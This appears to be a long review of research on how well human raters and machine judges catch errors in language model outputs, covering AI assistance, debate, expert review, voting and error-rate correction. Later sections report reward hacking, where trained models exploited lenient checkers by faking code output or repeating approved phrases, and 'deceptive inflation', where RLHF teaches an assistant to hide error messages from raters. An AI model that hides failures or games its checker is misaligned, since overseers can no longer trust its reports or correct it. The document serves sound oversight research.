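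Paying for accuracy didn't stop raters who saw the AI's reasoning and verdicts from relying on them too much, either. The researchers offered some raters a bonus equal to their hourly pay if they got at least 80% of their verdicts right. Unassisted raters who were offered the bonus were more accurate on the sentences that the AI got wrong (67.1% instead of 61.4%), but their overall accuracy didn't change significantly.

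*Confirmation bias* (2025), which describes two studies of oversight methods, similarly concludes that it is hard to give useful help to people who can see an AI's answer and know that the AI is usually right.

### Is it better to argue both sides?

Showing people an opposing explanation can keep them from following a wrong one. In Si and colleagues' experiment, this raised accuracy from 35% to 56% when ChatGPT's original explanation was wrong. But it lowered accuracy from 87% to 73% when the original was right, because people had to choose between two arguments that could both sound convincing. People who saw both explanations did no better than people who only read the passages.

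Jain and colleagues' version of debate showed raters two full AI reports, one arguing that the sentence was accurate and the other that it was inaccurate. Raters didn't over-rely on the AI, but they didn't benefit from it either. Their accuracy was 64.9%, compared with 67.3% for unassisted raters, a difference that wasn't statistically significant. The reports were long, and the researchers suspect that many raters ignored them. The researchers also hadn't trained the AI to argue for both sides.

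A newer study, *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026), is more positive. Human judges were right 41.3% of the time before a debate and 57.6% afterwards. This compares their verdicts with their own earlier beliefs, so it doesn't show that a debate works better than giving people the evidence. Accuracy on related topics also rose, from 50.6% to 58.4%, but the p-value was 1.0, so the rise is no evidence for the paper's claim that the benefit carried over.

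Debate had mixed effects when the judge was a weaker language model. In one setting, it raised GPT-5.2's accuracy from 84.9% to 90.4%, but Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to 78.9%, a change that wasn't statistically significant. A developer can't assume that a result for one judge will hold for another, or that a model judge is a good substitute for a person.

### Does the benefit last?

In Jain and colleagues' study, individual raters working without help from the AI were right about 75.1% of all the sentences in the first round and 82.7% in a later one. The researchers think accuracy rose because many raters had done similar tasks in between. Some of the improvement could also have come from weaker raters dropping out.

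Once raters had improved, the AI's evidence no longer helped significantly. With practised raters judging the low-confidence sentences, overall accuracy was 90.3% without help, 90.5% with the AI's evidence, and 88.9% when raters saw everything, including the AI's verdict and confidence. On the 280 low-confidence sentences, showing raters everything lowered individual accuracy by a statistically significant amount, from 74.1% to 70.0%.

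The 91.3% result is harder to interpret because the unassisted raters behind the 89.3% figure worked in the first round, while the raters with evidence worked later, when many had already taken part in earlier experiments. Practised raters reached 90.3% without help, even with fewer votes per sentence to combine. Practice may therefore account for about half of the two-point gain, and possibly more.

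The earlier test of nine kinds of help doesn't have this problem, because all the groups worked at around the same time. Evidence may therefore help newcomers but do little for people who have learned to find it themselves. The AI in this study was built on a 2024 model, and a better one might leave fewer verdicts that people can improve on.

A developer who gives raters an AI assistant should therefore keep comparing how accurate its current raters are with and without the assistant, using items whose correct answers are known. Those items need to include some that the assistant gets wrong, because an average over all items can hide the harm it does on those.

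## Do experts, extra raters or a second review do better?

If practised raters gain little from an AI assistant, a developer could instead hire specialists, ask several people to check each claim, or have someone review the first verdicts.

### How accurate are specialists in their own fields?

*DeepFact* (Huang, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2026) recruited PhD students to check long research reports written by AI systems. Each student wrote six questions on subjects they had published about, then picked the three reports they felt most confident about checking. The students could see the whole report, but they had to find and read the evidence themselves and judge each claim against the wider literature, not just the source it cited. This task is much harder than comparing a summary with a document on the same screen.

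About a quarter of the claims were known-answer items. To make the false ones, the researchers altered sentences from the reports, copying the kinds of mistakes they had seen AI systems make. In one sentence about antibiotic resistance, they swapped the two papers credited with the findings. In another, they changed one resistance gene per 1,000 bacterial cells to one per 300. They also rewrote a claim about language learners so that "grit" became the main factor in listening scores instead of one among several. The true items were narrow claims that a language model and then a person had checked against the cited source.

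The students earned about $30 an hour and knew that full payment depended on passing a hidden test. On their own, they got 60.8% of the known-answer items right.

That figure isn't comparable with a score from a balanced test, because 120 of the 143 items were false. Someone would have scored 84% by rejecting every claim and 16% by accepting every claim.

The scoring rule is also unclear. Students could label a claim "supported", "inconclusive" or "contradictory". The researchers merged the last two labels when they scored AI checkers, but did not report in the paper or its appendices whether they did the same for people. If they did, the students gave 56 wrong verdicts. Only 23 items were true, so at most 23 of those verdicts could be false alarms, and the students missed between 33 and 56 of the 120 planted errors, or 28% to 47%. If students had to pick the exact label, one who called a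 contradicted claim "inconclusive" would have been marked wrong without missing the error, so the real miss rate could be lower.

About 41% of all the claims in the test set were unsupported, so the rarity of errors can't explain the misses, but lack of time might. The published hours suggest that students spent less than half an hour on the average claim, while in the researchers' own pilot a difficult claim could take hours. The sample was also small. The test set covers 15 reports, which at three per student means only five students.

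### Do experts miss fewer errors than other people?

Huang and colleagues had no lay group for comparison. Cecil and Freedman did compare different groups checking medical chatbot answers, and the medical professionals did worst. Judged against medical experts' later verdicts, they caught 12% of the known errors, compared with 22% for students training for medical jobs and 37% for AI researchers.

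The comparison wasn't fair, because each group had only six to eight people and they checked different sections of the answers. Only the professionals could rely on memory instead of looking for a source. A doctor, for example, may see no reason to look up an answer that sounds right. This may explain the ranking better than any difference in ability.

When raters can see the source, familiarity with the task may matter more than expertise in the subject. Nahum, Calderon and colleagues (2024), in *Are LLMs Better than Reported?*, showed workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk a source passage and a short text, and asked whether the two were consistent. The researchers rejected almost half of the submitted work for problems such as copied or meaningless explanations. In the remaining work, three workers judged each of 400 texts, and even their majority verdicts were close to chance.

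The "experts" in this study were two of the researchers, who knew the guidelines well but weren't specialists in the subjects of the texts. Their decisions helped determine the gold labels, so the study can't measure how many errors they missed. The crowdworkers were hired cheaply, with little screening and no training. Those who judged more texts tended to be more accurate, either because they learned or because the careless ones left early.

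### What does a second review add?

Huang and colleagues then had an AI agent, a system that searches for and reads sources by itself, check the same claims. If its verdict differed from a student's, the student read its reasoning and decided whether to change the label. The researchers repeated this with two stronger agents. They didn't tell the students how good the agents were, and warned them that either the agent's verdict or their own could be wrong.

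| Round | Agent | Claims needing a student's attention | Accuracy on known-answer items |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | 621 | 60.8% |
| 1 | SmolAgents with GPT-4.1 | 361 | 80.4% |
| 2 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-4.1 | 247 | about 86% |
| 3 | DeepFact-Eval with GPT-5 | 182 | 90.9% |

The three rounds of review together took about half as much expert time as the first round of checking. When Peisakhovsky and colleagues re-audited DeFacto, they also had people judge a model's objections.

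By the last round, the students gave at most 13 wrong verdicts on planted errors, a miss rate of at most 11% if the researchers merged the two rejecting labels. The students later confirmed 99.3% of the known-answer items, but only after the researchers had shown them how the items were made, so their agreement is weak evidence that the gold labels were right.

### Were the students using judgement or deferring?

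The published breakdown of the first review lets us compare what the students did with what they would have scored by copying the agent.

| Student's first verdict | Agent's verdict | Items | Right after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 64 | 64 |
| Right | Wrong | 23 | 19 |
| Wrong | Right | 40 | 32 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 16 | 0 |

The agent alone was right on 104 items, or 73%, so a student who always deferred to it would have scored the same. A student who never deferred would have stayed at 61%. The students reached 80% because they accepted 32 of the agent's 40 correct challenges but only four of its 23 incorrect ones, which looks like good judgement.

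But most of the items were false, so students could produce the same pattern simply by rejecting a claim whenever they or the agent found a problem. Rejecting a planted error is always right, so these students would accept the agent's correct objections and ignore its mistaken reassurances without weighing the evidence. The habit would fail on true claims, but there were only 23 of those, and the breakdown doesn't separate them from the false ones. A test with equal numbers of true and false claims would show how much of the gain came from judgement.

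The later rounds have no such breakdown. The strongest agent's verdicts matched 87.2% of the final labels across the whole test set, so the students evidently didn't just copy it. Some of the improvement could also have come from seeing the same claims again. No group rechecked its work without an agent, so we can't tell how much a second look alone would have helped.

The researchers also had AI agents review one another. The labels were always more accurate after review than before, even when the reviewer was the weaker agent. Comparing two sets of evidence therefore seems to help even when no person is involved.

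Only disagreements triggered a review, so the first review skipped the 16 items that the student and the first agent both got wrong. The students made 12 other mistakes in that review but ended with only 13 mistakes in total, so stronger agents must have later exposed at least three of the 16.

### What did medical experts find in answers that others had passed?

For each of the 834 sections sent for adjudication, Cecil and Freedman compared the medical expert's verdict with those of the first annotators:

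| First annotator | Medical expert | Share of comparisons |
|---|---|---|
| No error | Error | 70.3% |
| Error | Error | 14.0% |
| No error | No error | 13.1% |
| Error | No error | 2.6% |

The 70.3% is a share of all the comparisons, including those where the expert saw no error, so it isn't a miss rate. Among comparisons where the expert did see an error, the first annotator had passed the section 83% of the time. The 83% isn't an overall miss rate either, because the researchers chose the sections mainly for disagreement.

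Counting only disputed claims can make raters' miss rate look higher than it is. Suppose two raters check a set of claims that contains 100 errors. Both catch 80, only one catches another ten, and both miss the last ten. That makes 30 misses in 200 verdicts, a miss rate of 15%. If only the disputed claims go to an adjudicator, the adjudicator sees just the ten errors that one rater caught and the other missed, so the miss rate in that pool is 50%.

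The medical pool probably lost few easy errors this way, since the first annotators unanimously marked an error in only six sections. But more than half of the sections with factual claims never reached an adjudicator, and nobody knows how many errors they contain.

Some of the "misses" were also outside the first annotators' job. Their instructions said they didn't need to verify references, but the medical experts could count citing a non-existent paper as a minor error.

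The earlier reviewers' comments influenced the experts too. The experts saw an error in 65% of their judgements before reading the comments, and in another 20% only afterwards. The question after the comments told them to assume the comments were correct, and experts who had first said they would need to do more research then marked an error in almost every case. So the 65% is more trustworthy than the final figure, although the experts already knew that some reviewer had objected to each section. Before reading any comments, they called 35% of the sections seriously wrong, so the first annotators' misses weren't all trivial.

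Sometimes a comment clearly helped. One chatbot answer listed both Crohn's disease and ulcerative colitis as causes of greasy stools. The medical expert first saw no error, then read GPT-5's objection and agreed that ulcerative colitis usually doesn't cause them, because it affects a part of the gut well past where the body absorbs fat.

### What did GPT-5 miss?

GPT-5 passed 173 of the 834 sections (20.7%) that the medical experts marked as wrong. It also flagged 62 sections that they considered correct. GPT-5 would have caught many more of the known errors than the first annotators did, but it would have missed some that people had found.

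Cecil and Freedman saw the same thing in MedExpert, an existing dataset of chatbot answers about pregnancy and young adults' mental health. Medical experts confirmed 51 of 65 objections that GPT-5 raised to sections the original annotators had passed. They also confirmed 32 of 59 objections that the original annotators had raised and GPT-5 hadn't. The original annotators may have left some of the errors that GPT-5 found unmarked on purpose, because they were looking mainly for mistakes that could harm a patient.

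### How far can we trust the adjudicators?

The adjudicators often disagreed about which sections were correct. In 114 cases, two medical experts reviewed the same section. At least one saw no error in 24 of these, but both saw no error in only two. Medical experts and fact-checkers gave different verdicts 27% of the time. For example, a chatbot said that Rocky Mountain spotted fever can cause long-term fatigue in teenagers. The fact-checker could find no evidence for this and called it a fabrication, while the medical expert thought it was correct.

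Adjudicators could also agree on a label for conflicting reasons. Another answer gave the typical calorie needs of people with cystic fibrosis as 200% to 300% of the usual amount, which GPT-5 flagged as too high. The fact-checker agreed, citing hospital advice that many teenagers with the disease need 30% to 50% more than their peers. The medical expert thought many children do need two or three times the usual amount, but objected to other parts of the section. Both recorded a major error, so this counts as agreement in the data.

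### When do extra raters help?

Suppose three raters check the same 1,000 claims, of which 100 are wrong. Each rater misses 40% of the errors and flags 10% of the correct claims. Suppose also that their mistakes are independent, meaning one rater's mistake on a claim doesn't make another's more likely.

With a majority vote, an error gets through if at least two of the three raters miss it, and the chance of that is 3 × 0.4² × 0.6 + 0.4³, or about 35%. If any single flag sends the claim to a reviewer, an error escapes review only if all three raters miss it, and the chance falls to 0.4³, or 6.4%.

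| | Errors missed | Correct claims flagged |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 40 | 90 |
| Majority of three | 35 | 25 |
| Any of three flags | 6 | 244 |

The majority vote takes three times as many ratings and catches only about five more errors, though it also reduces false alarms, which is its main benefit. When raters miss more than half of the errors, a majority vote raises the miss rate. If three independent raters each missed 79% of errors, roughly the rate for Cecil and Freedman's first annotators on the known errors, a majority vote would miss 89%.

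The any-flag rule catches far more errors, but someone has to review 338 claims, only 94 of which are wrong. Even a single rater's flags are right only 40% of the time in this example. Kasner and colleagues' annotators did only slightly better, so that rate isn't unusually low.

The reviewer will make mistakes too. If they wrongly clear 20% of the real errors they review, the whole process misses 25 errors instead of six. That is still better than the majority vote, but it takes three raters for every claim and a fourth for one claim in three.

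All of this depends on the raters missing different errors. Suppose instead that 30 of the 100 errors are so well hidden that nobody notices them, and each rater also misses ten of the other 70 by chance. Each rater's miss rate is still 40%:

| | Misses if independent | Misses if 30 errors fool everyone |
|---|---|---|
| One rater | 40 | 40 |
| Majority of three | 35 | 34 |
| Any of three flags | 6 | 30 |

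Under the any-flag rule, the two cases differ by 24 errors, although nobody could distinguish them using the raters' individual scores. Adding a fourth or tenth rater would catch hardly any of the 30 missed errors. To catch them, the developer would need someone who checks differently or knows something the other raters don't.

### Do people miss the same errors?

Two people's misses are sometimes close to independent. Researchers who review medical studies often have two people read each abstract to reduce the chance of discarding a relevant paper. *Characteristics and recovery methods of studies falsely excluded during literature screening* describes a trial by Gartlehner and colleagues in which single readers missed 13.4% of the relevant papers and pairs missed 2.5%. If the misses had been independent, pairs would have missed 1.8%. But the task was to recognise a relevant topic, and two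 people may be more likely to miss the same error when checking a summary for subtle mistakes.

The PhD students' mistakes were also nearly independent of their first AI agent's. The students were wrong on 56 of the 143 known-answer items and the agent on 39. If their mistakes were unrelated, both would be wrong on about 15 items, and both were wrong on 16. This helps explain why the first review raised accuracy so much, although mistakes might not be as independent for other kinds of errors or stronger agents.

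Other results suggest that reviewers can miss the same errors. Jain and colleagues found that a majority vote of ordinary fact-checking raters can help much less than it would if they made their mistakes independently. Cecil and Freedman told GPT-4.1 to insert a factual error into 140 of their chatbot answers. In up to 35 of these, neither the first annotators nor GPT-5 flagged the intended error, though GPT-4.1 may not always have inserted one. If it always did, the annotators and the newer model missed the same errors in up to a quarter of the answers.

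Nahum and colleagues' results with crowdworkers show how the any-flag rule might perform when raters are weak and can see the source. At least one of the three workers objected to about 64% of the texts, so the rule would have sent those to a reviewer. Of the texts that all three accepted, 37.9% were inconsistent according to both the original and the corrected labels. The published figures imply that the rule would have missed about a quarter of the inconsistent texts. The errors in those texts weren't necessarily hard to spot, because workers who are close to guessing will often all miss the same error by chance.

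The two researchers in that study, by contrast, first judged the disputed texts separately, without seeing the original labels or the models' verdicts. They agreed 76% of the time, then discussed their disagreements. Of the label changes that followed, 69% were from "consistent" to "inconsistent", because one researcher had noticed a problem the other had overlooked. The discussion could also have swayed them the wrong way, but judging separately at least revealed the disputed errors.

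A second opinion is less useful when the second person defers to the first. In Huang and colleagues' pilot, annotators with a slightly different specialism often went along with the main annotator's judgement, which raised agreement without making the labels more accurate.

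## What follows for human oversight of AI?

Developers usually combine thousands of raters' verdicts on individual claims, either to estimate how often a model is wrong or to train the model. The errors raters miss cause different problems in each case.

### How wrong is a measured error rate?

Suppose raters catch a share *h* of a model's errors and wrongly flag a share *f* of its correct claims. If the true error rate is *p*, the share of claims they flag is

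m = p × h + (1 − p) × f

Take raters with *h* = 0.6 and *f* = 0.05, checking two models:

| True error rate | Errors caught per 1,000 claims | False alarms per 1,000 claims | Measured error rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 60 | 45 | 10.5% |
| 2% | 12 | 49 | 6.1% |

The first measurement is nearly right, but only because 40 missed errors and 45 false alarms almost cancel out. In the second, about 80% of the flags are false alarms. The second model makes a fifth as many errors as the first, but a developer relying on these measurements would think it makes more than half as many.

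*How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) shows that this kind of bias changes direction at a particular error rate, which for these raters is f / (f + 1 − h), or about 11%. The raters underestimate model error rates above that point and overestimate those below it.

Solving the first equation for *p* gives a correction, known as the Rogan–Gladen estimator:

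p = (m − f) / (h − f)

For the second model, this gives (0.061 − 0.05) / (0.6 − 0.05) = 0.02, which matches the true 2%. A developer can estimate *h* and *f* from items whose correct answers are already known.

### When does the correction fail?

If raters flag errors only slightly more often than correct claims, *h* − *f* is close to zero, and dividing by it magnifies small mistakes in the other numbers.

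Even with better raters, the correction needs a very precise estimate of *f* when errors are rare. If the developer of the second model estimated *f* at 6% instead of 5%, the corrected error rate would fall from 2% to 0.2%. With 475 correct known-answer items, the standard error of *f* would be about one percentage point, so a mistake of that size would be common. Getting the corrected rate to within about half a percentage point would take around 6,000 such items.

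The catch rate can also change from one model to the next. Suppose a new model still gets 10% of claims wrong, but its errors are subtler and raters catch only 30% of them. The measured error rate is 7.5%. A developer who corrects it with the old *h* of 0.6 gets 4.5% and concludes that the error rate has more than halved when it hasn't changed.

Automatic checkers have shown this problem. In *Checking the Checkers*, a survey by Gupta and Joshi (2026), one checker's catch rate fell from 68% to 17% as the model it was checking became stronger. In *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, Fiedler (2026) had two machine judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. For both judges, *h* − *f* was much lower on one model's answers (0.09 and 0.18) than on the other's (0.38 and 0.53). Applying one model's correction to both could make the better model look worse, with a confidence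 interval that made the wrong ranking look conclusive. So each new model needs its own known-answer items, with errors like the ones it actually makes.

A measured error rate of zero may also be misleading. *Catching One in Five* (2026) describes a machine judge that missed most of the known kinds of error in a commercial chatbot. If such a judge finds no errors, the model may have made none, or it may have made only the kinds that the judge never catches. Someone has to check a sample independently to find out which.

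Lee and colleagues calibrate machine judges against human verdicts, which they treat as the truth, so their correction also carries over any mistakes in those verdicts. If the verdicts came from the raters in the table, correcting the judge's score for the second model would give 6.1%, the share that the raters would flag. A perfect judge would look poor when measured against these raters, because it would agree with only 12 of their 61 flags.

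### Checking a random sample of what raters passed

Another approach is to choose claims for adjudication at random, with known probabilities, as *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels* (2026) recommends. This doesn't require a model of the raters' mistakes. Disputed claims can have a higher chance of selection, but claims that everyone accepted must have some chance too. Cecil and Freedman's medical adjudication mostly left out the claims that everyone accepted.

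Suppose raters check 10,000 claims from the second model. They flag 610 and pass 9,390, including 80 errors they missed. An adjudicator reviews all the flagged claims and a random 500 of the passed ones, 1,110 reviews in total, and finds about four misses in the sample. Each sampled claim represents about 19 passed claims, so the estimate is roughly 80 misses. Adding the 120 or so errors confirmed among the flagged claims gives about 200 errors, or an error rate of 2%, with a standard error of about 0.4 percentage points. This estimate still relies on the adjudicator being right.

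### What do misses do to training?

If a model earns one point whenever a rater accepts a claim, a correct claim earns 1 − *f* on average and a wrong one earns 1 − *h*, so the difference is again *h* − *f*. For the raters in the table, a correct claim earns 0.95 and a wrong one 0.40. The difference of 0.55 is a little over half of what perfect raters would give, but it still favors correct claims.

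That changes if raters miss some kinds of error much more often than others. Suppose they catch 90% of wrong numbers and 30% of plausible additions. If the two are equally common, raters still catch 60% of errors overall. But a wrong number now scores 0.10 on average and a plausible addition 0.70, so training discourages wrong numbers much more strongly. If raters also like extra detail enough to add more than 0.25 points, inventing a detail scores higher than leaving it out.

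*From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes labelling errors caused by the item, the annotator and the circumstances. One tired rater's misses mostly average out over a large group. But if the item is deceptive, most raters will miss the same thing, and hiring more of them won't help. *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (2025) argues that people short of time tend to make this kind of systematic error.

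The best controlled evidence on how reward errors affect training comes from automatic checkers. In *An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough*, Plesner, Guzmán and Athalye (2026) trained a model to write code and sometimes reversed the rewards for all its attempts at a problem. Reversing them 20% of the time lowered the final score by less than one percentage point on average, although the confidence interval includes a loss of almost three. Each reversed reward cancels out a correct one, so on average 60% of the signal remains. The researchers made a new choice of which rewards to reverse each time, so the model had no consistent mistake to exploit.

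*Delay, Plateau, or Collapse* (Egashira, Vero and colleagues, 2026) describes a model trained on arithmetic with a checker that accepted any answer containing a certain word. With normal training, the model got 85.6% of problems right. When the word was "python", it got 0.6%, because it had learned to write code and make up the output. When the word was "Certainly", it mostly kept doing the arithmetic and got 64.3%.

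Another of their checkers, more like a lenient rater, accepted wrong answers that were numerically close to the right one. After about 50 training steps it was accepting nearly all of the model's wrong answers, and the model stopped improving. Zhang and colleagues warn that a rater who passes summaries that are only mostly faithful may have a similar effect.

People are less consistent than these checkers, which may limit the damage. When a trigger word worked only half the time, the model didn't learn to exploit it. Gupta and Joshi's survey of 58 studies also includes flawed software tests that raised a model's training reward without hurting its real accuracy. They conclude that a checker's error rate matters less than whether the model can find an error and reproduce it. A plausible-sounding detail seems easy for a language model to reproduce, but these studies didn't train models on human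 ratings of grounded claims.

### What if raters see only part of what happened?

In *When Your AIs Deceive You*, Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) modelled RLHF with raters who can't see everything the AI did. What really happened, *s*, has a true value G(*s*). The rater sees only an observation of *s*, considers what might have produced it, and judges the average value of those possibilities, G<sub>obs</sub>(*s*). With enough comparisons, training leads the AI to maximise G<sub>obs</sub> instead of G.

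In Lang and colleagues' main example, an AI assistant installs software and the rater sees only a log, from which the assistant can hide error messages. If a package is missing from the log, the assistant may have skipped it, or it may have tried to install it, failed and hidden the error. Unless the rater is suspicious enough, a hidden failure scores better than a visible one, and the assistant learns to hide errors. They call this deceptive inflation.

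Too much suspicion causes a different problem. In a second example, a successful installation leaves no message unless the assistant turns on detailed logging. A rater who distrusts the absence of a message teaches the assistant to produce long logs that nobody wants to read. Lang and colleagues call this overjustification.

They prove that, under certain conditions, RLHF must cause at least one of these problems. The proof assumes that what happened fully determines what the rater sees. It compares the behaviour that looks best to raters with the behaviour that really is best, in cases where the two differ. For any behaviour,

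apparent value − true value = average overestimate − average underestimate

The behaviour that RLHF favours looks better to raters than the best behaviour but is actually worse. Raters must therefore either overestimate it more than the best behaviour (deceptive inflation) or underestimate it less (overjustification).

The same thing can happen with a summary when a rater has only an extract from the source and the summary includes a detail that isn't in it. Suppose the rater values a supported detail at +1 and an invented one at −4. If they think there is a 90% chance that the rest of the source supports the detail, its expected value is 0.9 × 1 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.5, so they reward it even if the model made it up. If they put the chance below 80%, they penalise the detail even if it is true, and the model may start padding its summaries with quotations to prove every detail.

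A developer could try to allow for this by giving the training algorithm information about what raters saw and believed. In Lang and colleagues' small simulations, this led to the best behaviour in three of four cases where ordinary RLHF had failed. But if two outcomes look identical to raters, the developer may never be able to learn from their ratings which one they would prefer.

### Does a rater who doesn't look fit this model?

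The idea of partial observation applies to some extent even when raters have all the evidence. A rater who has the whole document but reads only a tenth of it has, in effect, seen only a tenth. Lang and colleagues mention the time it takes to evaluate everything a model does as one reason to expect partial observation. Their framework also allows raters to hold any belief about what happened, so it covers a rater who reads the right passage and misunderstands it.

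But no rater can read a hidden passage, whereas different raters may read different parts of a visible document. In the example above, suppose raters check a random 10% of the details. An invented detail then earns 0.9 × 0.5 − 0.1 × 4 = +0.05 on average. If they check more than about 11%, say one detail in eight, the average becomes negative, as long as the model can't predict which details they will check. If they check only details that look odd, the model can learn to invent ones that don't, and the unread parts of the source are then no more useful for catching inventions than hidden ones.

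*Attention Limited Reward Learning* (Xing, 2026) models this kind of rater more directly. It writes the log-odds that a rater chooses one answer over another as η + βΔ, where Δ is the difference in quality the rater would see after careful thought, β is how much of that difference the rater's attention picks up, and η is any habit or preference unrelated to quality. A nearly even vote can mean that the two answers are about equally good or that one is much better and people didn't notice, and votes alone can't distinguish these cases.

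Uneven attention can produce the wrong ranking even when every majority is right. This example uses the odds in one of Xing's, with 100 votes on each pair of answers, where A is best and C is worst:

| Pair | Votes for the better answer | Votes for the worse answer |
|---|---|---|
| A against B | 60 | 40 |
| A against C | 60 | 40 |
| B against C | 88 | 12 |

A wins 120 votes in total and B wins 128. When every pair receives the same number of votes, a Bradley–Terry model ranks answers by their total wins, so it puts B first. B's total is higher because raters can easily see its advantage over C.

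More votes won't fix that ranking. Even when raters' attention is equal and known, halving it roughly quadruples the votes a developer needs to tell which of two answers is better, and at zero attention no number of votes is enough. Xing suggests recording how long people take to decide. In an experiment where 25 people compared the angles of bars, response times revealed a little about how large the difference was, while choices revealed almost nothing. For grounded claims, a log of which passages raters opened might be more useful.

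### The case that harder work will go worse

If raters overlook errors even with the evidence on the same screen, they should do worse when they must also find the evidence and understand an unfamiliar subject. Even raters with time and expertise may miss errors. McAleese and colleagues' code reviewers had both, and an AI critic still caught many more of the planted bugs.

A common proposal for scalable oversight is to split hard work into small pieces that people can check. This relies on people being good at the small checks, since one missed error can invalidate a proof. DeFacto's annotators missed about 24% of the individual errors in short summaries. If a long piece of work contains ten errors and people catch each one independently with 76% probability, they have only a 6% chance of catching all ten.

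Training may make the problem worse. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains that even if a reward model is accurate on average, training can push an AI towards answers that the reward model overrates. The remaining errors would then be the ones people are worst at catching.

### The case that people can fix these failures

A person who doesn't know the mathematics can't judge a difficult proof, however hard they concentrate. But almost anyone who overlooked the claim that the Ellerby ferry carries cars would agree it was wrong once shown the words "no cars". If finding the error is the difficult part, software can do much of the searching.

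Several results support this. Students who entered data twice and let a computer compare the entries left far fewer errors than those who checked by eye. PhD students in Huang and colleagues' study became much more accurate after reviewing AI agents' objections. In the example with ten errors, the first check leaves 2.4 on average, and a second check that is equally good and independent of the first leaves about 0.6.

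Splitting the work can sometimes help with missing expertise too. In *Towards Scalable Oversight via Partitioned Human Supervision* (2025), specialists say only whether the answer lies in their own field. A heart specialist may not know what disease a patient has but can rule out heart disease. Combining many of these partial answers gives an estimate of how accurate an AI is. But the method needs a fixed list of possible answers, which a research report doesn't have.

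McAleese and colleagues' result fits both views, since the people missed the bugs and the machine found them. It matters more whether people recognise an error once someone points it out. They probably do when the error is a changed number or an invented name. But Seo and colleagues' two reviewers often disagreed at first about disputed claims, even though they had the documents and the models' objections. People may still find dropped qualifiers and partial support difficult to judge, however carefully they check.

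The repairs also work only if the second check finds errors the first one missed. None of this shows that difficult tasks can always be split into claims that can be checked against a source, and a plan can be bad even if every sentence in it is faithful to its source.

### Why hiding the source tests a different problem

In many debate experiments, two AI systems or people argue for opposing answers to a question about a text that the judge can't read. The experimenters withhold the text to imitate a future in which AI systems know things that their supervisors don't. According to Jain and colleagues, earlier studies found that debate helps only when the debaters know things that the judge doesn't.

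If debate helps judges who can't see the source text, it won't necessarily help judges who can. A judge without the text has little to go on, so even one accurate quotation can improve their verdict. A judge who has the text could have found that quotation unaided, so debate helps them only if it draws attention to something they would have missed. It could also do harm if they read the arguments instead of the source.

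These experiments also can't show how often people fail to check the source, because the judges don't have access to it. To test whether debate remedies inattention, researchers would need to give every judge the source and the same amount of time, but show the debate to only half of them.

### What do people add when machine judges are more accurate?

Jain and colleagues cite a 2024 review by Vaccaro and colleagues, which found that people have more trouble improving on an AI's decisions when the AI is better than they are. People can still help if their mistakes differ from the AI's. Suppose an AI judge misses 20 of 100 errors and a person misses 40. If their misses are independent, only eight errors get past both, but all 20 get past both if the person catches only errors that the AI also catches.

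Adding another machine judge may help less than it seems. Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, a paper from Apple, had nine models judge whether one short text supported another, contradicted it or did neither. With *k* judges whose errors have an average correlation of φ, the number of effectively independent votes is

k / (1 + (k − 1)φ)

Nine judges with a correlation of 0.391 are equivalent to about 2.2 independent judges. All nine were wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas independent judges would almost never all be wrong on the same item. The majority vote was no better than the best single judge.

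Kohli estimates that a panel of ten people would have between 4.0 and 5.8 effective votes. That comparison favours people, because the gold label was the majority verdict of 100 people. If most of them had missed the same thing, their mistake would have been recorded as the correct answer.

Newer models are more accurate, but they also share more of their mistakes. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence*, Hossain, Yousefi and Lim (2026) had GPT-5.6 Sol, Claude Opus 5 and Grok 4.5 choose the better of two answers. Each was right 91% to 93% of the time, and their errors had a correlation of 0.56. This means that when one judge is wrong, another is also wrong about 60% of the time, compared with about 8% if their errors were independent. Adding weaker models to the panel made its errors more varied but didn't make it more accurate than the three strong models together.

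### Does a judge miss the same errors as the model it checks?

Those experiments compared judges with one another, but for oversight it matters more whether a judge misses the errors of the model it is checking. There is good reason to expect this when the model adds a true detail from memory that the source doesn't mention, because a judge trained on similar text has probably learned it too. A person who has never heard of the detail may be more likely to look for it in the source.

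*Do LLMs Make More Mistakes If They Do Not Believe the Input Data?* (2026) found a related bias. Models wrote text from data that was either true or deliberately false, and machine judges scored how faithful the text was to the data. Compared with people, the judges scored the text slightly more leniently when the data was true. One judge penalized the text based on false data three to four times as heavily as another judge did. Its overall agreement with human raters did not reveal this. Without the second judge, the researchers might have concluded that the writing models had trouble with false data.

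A stronger judge can also change how two models compare. In a small pilot reported in *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026), one Claude model judged whether two models had added unsupported claims and found a barely statistically significant difference between them. When a stronger Claude model judged the same answers, it found many more such claims from both, and the difference disappeared.

People can therefore be useful even when they are less accurate than the judge. They can decide how strict the rule should be, measure how often the judge misses errors on each new model, and check a random sample of the claims the judge passes, including those it is confident about.

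Occasional checks may be enough to discover that a judge is failing, but not enough to prevent training from going wrong. Gupta and Joshi describe a case in which 94% of a model's outputs became "Thought Process:" because its machine judge tended to approve that kind of opening phrase. In Egashira and colleagues' experiments, using a perfect checker on every tenth training step let models recover from the milder failures. Preventing a complete collapse took one on every second step, far more than people could check by hand.
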